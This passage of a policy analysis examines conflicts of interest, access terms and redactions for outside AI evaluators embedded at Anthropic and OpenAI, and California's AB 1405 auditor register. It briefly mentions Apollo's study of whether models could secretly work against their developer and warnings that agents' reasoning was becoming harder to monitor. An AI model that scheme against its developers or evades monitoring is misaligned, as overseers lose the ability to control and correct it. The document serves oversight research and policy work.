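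Disclosure also doesn't settle whether the person should have worked on the report. METR's conflict of interest policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's first post, has a test for this. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether, if METR published all of it, an unaffiliated reasonable person would have "materially less trust in the assessment". For job talks, the answer might depend on whether the evaluator had sent an initial email or was negotiating a salary, and on whether she checked the arithmetic or wrote the conclusions. The answer matters more for this report than for most, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and readers have to rely on the team's judgement.

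#### Relatives and donors

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. His discussion starts with direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant, the same three relationships that Transluce's recusal rule covers. An adult sister is none of these, so the hypothetical founder could avoid the specific questions by giving her his shares, though he would still have an obvious reason to want them to rise in value.

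Friends are harder to include in a rule. A tester may know dozens of people at a developer, and a list of all of them would be of little use. METR's earlier disclosure that some project members had close personal relationships at AI companies suggests a workable limit, which is to cover only close relationships. Staff would have to judge which relationships are close, as they would under any rule about friendship.

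He also complains that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, the father invests in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. The unresolved dispute over Dustin Moskovitz's charitable holdings and METR's funding is similar. Protos cites a *Forbes* estimate that the donated holding could be as much as 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation.

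A rule about donors' investments would be harder to follow than one about payments. An evaluator knows who gave it money, but it may not know what the donor owns, especially if a foundation or fund holds the donor's shares in a private company. The evaluator could ask its largest donors about their investments and report their answers, including any refusal. That would cover a donor like the father in the example without requiring the evaluator to investigate everyone who gives $50.

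#### Ownership by a rival

Clause 2.2, as written, covers only control by the developer under assessment, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, or the other way round, without breaching it. Item 2.4(3) would require disclosure of the rival's shares, but disclosure is a weak remedy if the rival can tell the evaluator what to do.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Goodfire's role includes monitoring training runs. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, although 2.2 would not prevent the work.

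The public announcements establish the investment and the agreement with OpenAI but, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Investors often own a small share of a company and have little say in its daily work. Even a minority investor could be a source of future money, though, and Goodfire might expect Anthropic to welcome bad news about OpenAI. Readers of Goodfire's findings would need to know the size of Anthropic's stake and whether it came with a board seat.

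Other Forum documents already go further than 2.2. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter on evaluators inside companies, rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. SecureBio promises not to let "any AI developers" control its research or assessments. Changing 2.2 to match would be a small amendment. It would not affect an ordinary minority investment, which Anthropic's appears to be. Such an investment would still need disclosure and perhaps limits on what the evaluator does. Two American heart associations, for instance, let experts with ties to a competitor join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

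Bak-Coleman's remaining criticism is that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of future access. A better checklist would not help much, because nearly every evaluator would be listed as dependent on access, and the entry would rarely help a reader choose between them.

### What an organisation can publish without exposing anyone

Many of the ties in this dispute belong to organisations, so an evaluator can publish its fees, free computing credits, investments and corporate shareholders without revealing anything about an employee's private life. It can also group its donations by the donors' employers, as Transluce does, and leave out the donors' names. Colleagues may still guess the identity of a single donor who supplies much of the money, but readers would learn more about the evaluator's dependence from a count of donors in broad ranges than from a name.

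Evaluators may have other reasons to withhold information about themselves. METR sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with AI laboratories, into six levels, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Some of this confidentiality is easy to justify, since a relationship with a developer might involve an unannounced model, but a funder's identity usually doesn't need such protection.

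Staff ties are harder to disclose. An evaluator could publish a count, such as two former employees of the developer in a team of nine, and add that neither wrote the conclusions. That would answer most readers' questions without naming anyone. In a small team, however, a count may still identify people. Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI, and if it reported that one of them was discussing a job there, the other five would probably know who it was. Outsiders might work it out a few months later, when one of the six announced a new position.

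An organisation could reduce that risk by publishing annual totals for all its staff. For example, it could report that four people stood aside from evaluations during the year, two because of shares and two because of past jobs. This would show that it was using its recusal policy, but readers could not tell from the totals whether anyone who wrote a given report had a tie. METR's disclosure about the job talks was useful because it concerned a particular report, but being that specific also makes it easier to identify the evaluator.

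## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators can see far more than outsiders who test a finished model, but they depend on the company for more, including permission to talk to particular employees. The terms they work under can distort a report as much as their finances can, so readers need to know who picked the team and what the company could remove from the team's report, as well as which evaluators own shares.

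### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Amodei promised to bring in evaluators. It had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by mid-October. They signed in a personal capacity, but some were partly negotiating for their own employers, because they worked for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, each of which later got a place in one of the programmes.

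Under the letter's conditions, evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers host several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company. Evaluators have access similar to that of the developer's senior risk staff, can talk to employees one to one, and can go directly to the board. The developer may redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

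The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be open about "the broader terms of the evaluation" and developers to limit non-disclosure agreements. Contracts can prevent this openness, as when one kept OpenAI's name out of the original FrontierMath paper. The letter does not specify where evaluators should publish their conflicts of interest or in how much detail.

### The dispute over editorial control

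Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people who described the negotiations to Reuters. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

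Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the whole text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

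Approval rights would have had a precedent. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Technology companies normally require contractors to get permission before publishing company secrets. But the information a developer most wants to keep from its rivals may also be the best evidence of how dangerous a model is. A company that can approve the whole text could also remove an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret.

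### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

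METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

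Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its regulator.

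SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to make a good impression, whether or not anyone at Anthropic sees the offer as an incentive.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent of it, for example by holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it. Faculty, the Accenture business, doesn't fit that description because Anthropic pays for its work. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was paying because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources" (CNBC, 2026).

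The public knows a fair amount about METR's ties as an organisation, but much less about the six people. Neither Reuters nor CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* names them or reports whether Anthropic had a say in choosing them. METR's conflict policy applies to them, but readers cannot tell whether any of them used to work for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

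OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four "embedded assessors", each with a narrower job:

- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.
- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
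- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire is monitoring training runs and helping to correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work look more like consulting.

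OpenAI has more say over the people involved than Anthropic is known to have. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. A disclosure below the article says that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Approving team members lets OpenAI keep out someone who might pass secrets to a rival, but it could also let OpenAI reject someone known for harsh reports, and the public might never learn of the rejection.

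Apollo has published the most about its terms. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

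This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or gossip, but it makes private warnings difficult. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio. That employee therefore could not raise a concern with the assessors in confidence.

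| Term | Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of individuals | Not covered | Not reported | OpenAI approves them in many cases |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one to one | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees, others on request |
| Publication | Full editorial control | No veto over findings | After redaction; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
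| Grounds for redaction | Five listed interests, for a limited time | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information |
| Response to a redaction | Not covered | METR may dispute it publicly | Apollo may explain its effect |
| Protection from retaliation | Required, including against lawsuits | None reported | None reported |

Critics compared the announcement with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". The founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi thinks OpenAI picked four good organisations but points out that none of their projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

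The announcements don't give readers a full account of the assessors' ties. Apollo generally charges a market price, so a reader would want to know what OpenAI is paying. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI that became public through the press. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money may be a sign of independence, as thezvi suggests. But OpenAI might one day make another offer, and a register limited to existing shareholdings would not record that possibility.

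### How METR reported redactions

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how an evaluator can be open about evidence it cannot publish. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

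Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

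METR used both rights at the start of the published version, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR said it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A table listed important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also said that the table or the surrounding text accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

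METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that the claim depends on METR's judgement and can treat it with more caution than a claim with published figures. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, especially since much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

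Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This safety argument is serious, but it also suits Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot judge whether it justifies every redaction.

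McCandlish added that the assessment was separate from the embedding programme. METR's new terms for that programme should prevent redaction on this scale, though much depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories it may redact. A great deal of information about why research is speeding up could count as model architecture.

A statement about missing evidence also doesn't show that the developer was right to remove it, because an evaluator that can dispute redactions may not have reviewed them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

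### A similar statement for withheld ties

An evaluator could describe withheld ties in much the same way, as Epoch could have acknowledged a hidden funder without naming it. If every report had to include either such a statement or the words "no ties withheld", an evaluator would have to lie to conceal that it was withholding ties, which is riskier than staying silent.

However, the method would be less reliable for ties than for evidence. METR's statement is believable partly because Anthropic removed the evidence, and METR, which reported the removal, would presumably have preferred to publish it. An evaluator that withholds its own tie would be describing its own omission, so somebody else, such as the official who keeps the register, would need to read the full declaration and confirm that the public description was fair.

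METR could also judge how far its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, because its staff knew what had persuaded them. People are much worse at judging whether a friendship or a shareholding has influenced them, so a statement that a withheld tie "did not affect our findings" would be weak evidence. Readers would learn more from being told the kind of tie, its rough size and what the person did on the project.

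Some descriptions of withheld information would also reveal it. METR had this problem with a few of Anthropic's redactions, and any small team would have it with personal ties.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Good terms are of limited use if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

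One of them had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

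His colleague on the investigation gave a similar account, writing that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as calling the stated reasons "pretextual". The third researcher warned OpenAI's remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

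OpenAI maintains that all three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond that but did not publish the details.

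Without knowing OpenAI's internal rules, outsiders cannot tell whether these three went too far. A company may fairly dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to a well-meaning nonprofit, but an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator has to share sensitive information all the time.

The former employees feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to break with METR, but it did not, and METR was among the four assessors in November. The effect on other employees may last longer. One of the three wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Their fear is another reason a register should not name evaluators' friends at a developer.

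### Loss of access as punishment

A developer cannot dismiss an evaluator's staff, but it can end their access, usually without breaking an agreement. Transluce's six weeks will end anyway, and the eight weeks after that are intended but not guaranteed. METR's second project at OpenAI, on how the company monitors its models, still depends on agreement about its scope. After a critical report, OpenAI could delay the talks, give the next project to someone else, or offer a narrower scope and describe the restriction as a security measure.

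The fear of losing access can affect a report even if nobody makes a threat. During their Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood worried that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They acknowledged that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Readers know about this influence only because METR and Redwood volunteered it, and their account is better evidence of influence than any diagram of who funds whom.

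METR's later work on Anthropic suggests that evaluators can still publish unwelcome findings. Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. McCandlish responded by praising the value of outside evaluators. But METR may have had protection that a small evaluator in the lowest tier lacks. Amodei had singled it out as a suitable evaluator, so removing it would have embarrassed him.

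Publishing evaluators' names would probably not make this kind of punishment much easier. A developer already knows who is working in its offices, and OpenAI approves many of them in advance. Publication would matter more to people the developer doesn't know about. For example, if Transluce named the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who give it money, the two companies would learn which of their employees were funding criticism of them. Other developers could also use a public list to avoid hiring evaluators with a reputation for being harsh.

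Publishing the terms of access could make it easier to see when a developer punishes an evaluator by ending its access. If a register showed that an evaluator had employee-level access until March and none from April, journalists could ask why. They would also need the planned end date, because otherwise a pilot that ended on schedule would look the same as one the developer had quietly decided not to renew. The evaluator should also be free to give its own account of why access ended, which a broad non-disclosure agreement might prevent.

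Evaluators currently have little protection if their findings displease a developer. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, and OpenAI has promised Apollo not to redact results for being unfavourable. These promises protect publication, but neither guarantees that the evaluator will be invited back. Laws against dismissing whistleblowers would not help much, because the developer does not employ the evaluator. The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Secure funding would let an evaluator survive the loss of a developer's goodwill, but it could not replace the access the developer provides.

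The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would have the government license independent verification organisations. The head of Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers happy. Licensing alone would not solve the problem if developers could still choose among the licensed organisations.

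### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first developer of its kind to do so. It sold shares at $83, which closed that day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI may go public as early as 2027.

The listing makes divestment more practical. Previously, former employees who became evaluators could say they had no way to sell their shares. Staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, but an evaluator who still holds shares after that is choosing to keep them. Her employer can then reasonably ask her to sell them before she evaluates Anthropic or a competitor.

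The listing also makes new ties easier to acquire. Before it, an evaluator who owned Anthropic shares had probably worked there or had access to private investments. Now anyone can buy them in a few minutes, so a declaration that was accurate in October could be out of date by December. Many people will also own shares without choosing to. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) includes one firm's estimate that index-tracking funds will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Requiring evaluators to declare every pension fund that holds Anthropic would make the entries that matter harder to find.

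A public share price makes holdings easier to value, but the price changes. On the first day, 500 shares were worth $55,750 at the opening price and about $48,600 at the close. If a register reported values in bands rather than exact amounts, and one band ended at $50,000, this holding would have changed bands within hours. The rules would need to set a valuation date.

Evaluators may also receive more money through donations. The listing should make thousands of Anthropic's current and former employees millionaires, at least on paper. Some already support evaluators such as Transluce, and they will have more to give once they can sell their shares.

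An embedded evaluator may have inside information, such as learning about a serious incident or the strength of an unreleased model weeks before investors do. American law generally forbids trading on important unpublished information in breach of a duty of confidence. A ban on trading developers' shares during an evaluation, and for some time afterwards, would be easier to follow than a rule that required judging case by case what counts as important. The evaluator's employer would need a full record of holdings and trades to enforce the ban, but the public would need to know only that it exists and whether anyone has broken it.

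An evaluator who owns shares might be tempted to exaggerate some alarming results rather than be lenient. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before could alarm a regulator but please an investor.

Anthropic now has another reason to care about when an evaluator publishes, because a report on a dangerous incident could lower its share price. A company might ask for a delay until after its quarterly results. The Forum's letter lists five interests as acceptable grounds for redaction, and the share price is not among them.

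## California's register of AI auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own terms for embedded evaluators, and no law requires them to keep those terms. California has begun to write binding rules for some of the same work. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which will create a public register of AI auditors. The law bans some of the ties described above, but the register will not disclose any of them.

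### Who must register and what the public will see

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register on its website by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law.

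Each auditor has to give the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods

The agency will publish all of this, along with a registration number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Auditors may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure, and the law provides for no other redactions. Auditors have 90 days to report a change that makes their entry materially inaccurate.

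The register has no field for an auditor's ties, owners, staff or clients, so it is closer to a trade directory than to a register of interests. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, praised it for giving businesses one place to compare auditors' experience and qualifications.

The law does not say how long an entry must stay online. The agency has to list only currently registered auditors, so a reader might find no entry for an auditor the state had removed. Auditors give their reports to the company they examined, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish them. Each report must describe the limits of the audit, including material gaps in the evidence, but only the company is sure to see that description. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

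Registration could also be expensive. The agency estimated its costs at $5 million to $10 million a year, and the law lets it set annual fees high enough to recover reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower estimate, each would pay $50,000 a year. The state may charge less, and far more than 100 might register, because the law applies to AI systems of every kind. But a fee close to that would be a serious burden for a small nonprofit.

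### Individuals, firms and unpaid nonprofits

AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as any person, partnership or corporation that examines AI systems or models for a third party, so someone who works alone has to register. A firm would presumably register once, under its business name, and does not have to list the employees who do the work. The public could learn that a firm audits AI systems but not who carried out a particular audit.

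Evaluators who work for free are not exempt, because the ban covers conducting an audit as well as selling one. Whether it covers nonprofits is a little less clear. A companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly includes nonprofits and academic institutions in its definition of an auditor. AB 1405 mentions neither, so someone could argue that the legislature meant to leave them out. That argument seems weak for an incorporated nonprofit, which is a corporation in the ordinary sense of the word.

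Whether an evaluation counts as a covered audit will probably depend more on its purpose than on the evaluator's legal form. When METR measures how long a task a model can complete, it isn't checking whether anyone has complied with the law. A review of a developer's safety practices is harder to classify. California already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an evaluator that checks whether a developer is following its framework may be conducting a covered audit. An evaluator that does this on its own initiative could argue that it wasn't acting on behalf of a third party. The agency can adopt regulations, and it would be sensible to settle these questions before 2029.

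The register may at first have little to do with the most advanced models. According to the Assembly's final analysis of AB 1405, in August, California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI. The bill regulates the people who would carry out such audits if a later law required them.

### The independence rules

Auditors must turn down a covered audit if they have a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that one would reasonably expect to impair their independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself disqualify them.

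An earlier version of the rule barred an auditor from holding any financial interest in the audited company apart from payment for the audit. The final rule drops that ban and covers more kinds of ties, including business partnerships and perhaps family relationships, but it leaves more to judgement. An auditor with $2,000 of a developer's shares would have to decide whether the holding was large enough to matter, and outsiders would not know that the question had come up.

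Three narrower rules are easier to apply:

- Auditors may not assess their own work, such as a safety system they designed or operated for the company.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.
- A firm may not assign someone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months, if that job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

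The 2025 version barred auditors from accepting employment with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed them in any role in the previous 12 months. The final law has no such waiting period after an audit, so a tester could start negotiating with the developer within days of finishing one. The agency may adopt additional independence standards, but it might struggle to restore the waiting period. The 2025 version expressly set aside the part of California law that voids most non-compete agreements, and a regulation probably couldn't do that without action by the legislature.

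METR's recent assessment of Anthropic shows how California's approach differs from disclosure. One evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic, and METR told its readers. If the assessment had been a covered audit, which it probably wasn't, California's rule would have required the evaluator to end the talks or leave the project. The rule is better than disclosure at removing the conflict, but if the evaluator had broken it, readers could not have learned this from the register.

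Licensed accountants still have to register, but the state treats them as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

### How people can report misconduct

Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report until 10 years after the auditor's registration ends, and share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. The agency does not have to publish the reports. The law has no specific rule on protecting the identity of whoever makes a report.

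The agency may investigate a report but doesn't have to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own, so the main penalty is losing the right to conduct covered audits. Complaints about accountants in good standing go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

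Auditors may not punish employees who report violations to the state, or use employment contracts to silence them. These protections cover only the auditor's own staff, so they would not help a developer's employee who was fired for talking to an auditor. Two of the researchers dismissed by OpenAI believe this happened to them.

AB 1405 also leaves confidentiality largely to contracts. The 2025 version listed when an auditor could reveal a client's confidential information, such as during an official inquiry by a regulator, but the final version dropped that list. Nothing in the final version would override a clause like the one that kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI.

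### SB 813 and the funding of verification organisations

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. It instructs the Government Operations Agency to designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, a year before the deadline for the register. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO that wants to conduct covered audits will also need to register under AB 1405.

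The agency has to consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on the results. Another criterion is "no operational or management dependence" on the party the IVO assesses. If the agency reads those words strictly, they could exclude an evaluator that relies on a developer for computing power and early access to models, as METR does.

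SB 813 also comes closer than AB 1405 to requiring evaluators to disclose their funding sources. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report describing any changes in its funding that are relevant to conflicts of interest or independence. An organisation whose funding stayed the same would have no changes to report, even if most of its money came from one developer's employees. The constitutional limits on forcing nonprofits to name their donors may restrict how much detail the state can demand.

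The law does not require anyone to publish these reports. If an IVO redacts one, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, any published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The IVO must keep the full text for five years. The required description is a legal version of the statement about withheld ties suggested above, but the law doesn't assign an official to compare the redacted and full versions.

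One early version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified the AI model that caused the harm. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois, unlike California, has made audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

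Illinois's rule on financial interests is simpler than California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* summarises it as a ban on hiring an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other. The ban applies whether or not the interest would affect anyone's judgement. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for an Illinois audit. But the ban covers only interests between the auditor and its client, so Anthropic's stake would not by itself stop OpenAI from hiring Goodfire. California's broader wording on interests and relationships might also cover a rival's investment if it was large enough to threaten the auditor's objectivity.

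Illinois also requires developers to publish a version of each audit report, though they may redact it for reasons much like those in SB 813. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, which the developer keeps for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. A developer could therefore redact too much, and no official would have clear authority to check.

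At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. Licensed IVOs would judge whether the very largest developers' safety frameworks were adequate, and third-party auditors would certify that large developers were following their own frameworks. A senior Commerce Department official would write the rules for IVOs, including rules on conflicts of interest and "funding-transparency requirements", according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong. Those rules could lead to the disclosure that California's register lacks, depending on what the official chooses.

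The bill was still in a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. MLex (2026) reported that it would override state laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including third-party auditing. Illinois's audit requirement looks vulnerable. California's register might survive because AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors rather than developers.

### Supporters and opponents

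AB 1405 passed its final votes 29 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 6 in the Assembly. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared it to the rules for financial audits, which reduce risk in capital markets. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy argued in 2025 that enrolment would help the public judge how trustworthy auditors were, and that the conflict rules should prevent "egregious manipulation" of results. The group was describing the version with the stricter job rules, and it considered even that version only a starting point.

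Anthropic called AB 1405 a "simple but important step" towards a supply of qualified auditors. OpenAI also supported both California laws, though it would prefer a national standard. Their support committed them to little, because neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, led the criticism, arguing that independent audits don't suit every risk and that California was choosing a solution before it had identified the problem. It also objected that AI auditing was immature and lacked common standards, enough resources and a framework for auditors' professional conduct. The last objection partly supports AB 1405, which provides some of that framework. The objection about standards is stronger, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many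 safety questions they aren't. In a letter about SB 813, BSA warned that state rules could diverge from international ones, though it acknowledged that the bill directed the agency to align them where practicable.

An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that other states would probably copy California, and a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology described the two laws to CIO Dive as a first step towards more required audits. States that copy the register may leave out the same fields that California did.

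### Which ties a reader could find

California's register would have no required field for any of the eight kinds of tie listed at the start. The table shows how AB 1405 treats each tie and, because the law relies on people to report violations, who would be likely to know about it.

| Tie | Treatment under AB 1405 | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Shares kept from a former job | Barred if likely to impair independence | The tester, perhaps her employer |
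| Payment by the developer | Reasonable pay allowed | Auditor and developer |
| Donations from the developer's employees | General rule only | Auditor and donors |
| Free computing credits | General rule only | Auditor and developer |
| A spouse's job | General rule only | The tester, perhaps colleagues |
| A pending job offer | Negotiating or accepting barred during the audit | The tester and the developer |
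| Investment by a rival | General rule only | Auditor and investor |
| Dependence on future access | General rule only | Most people in the field |

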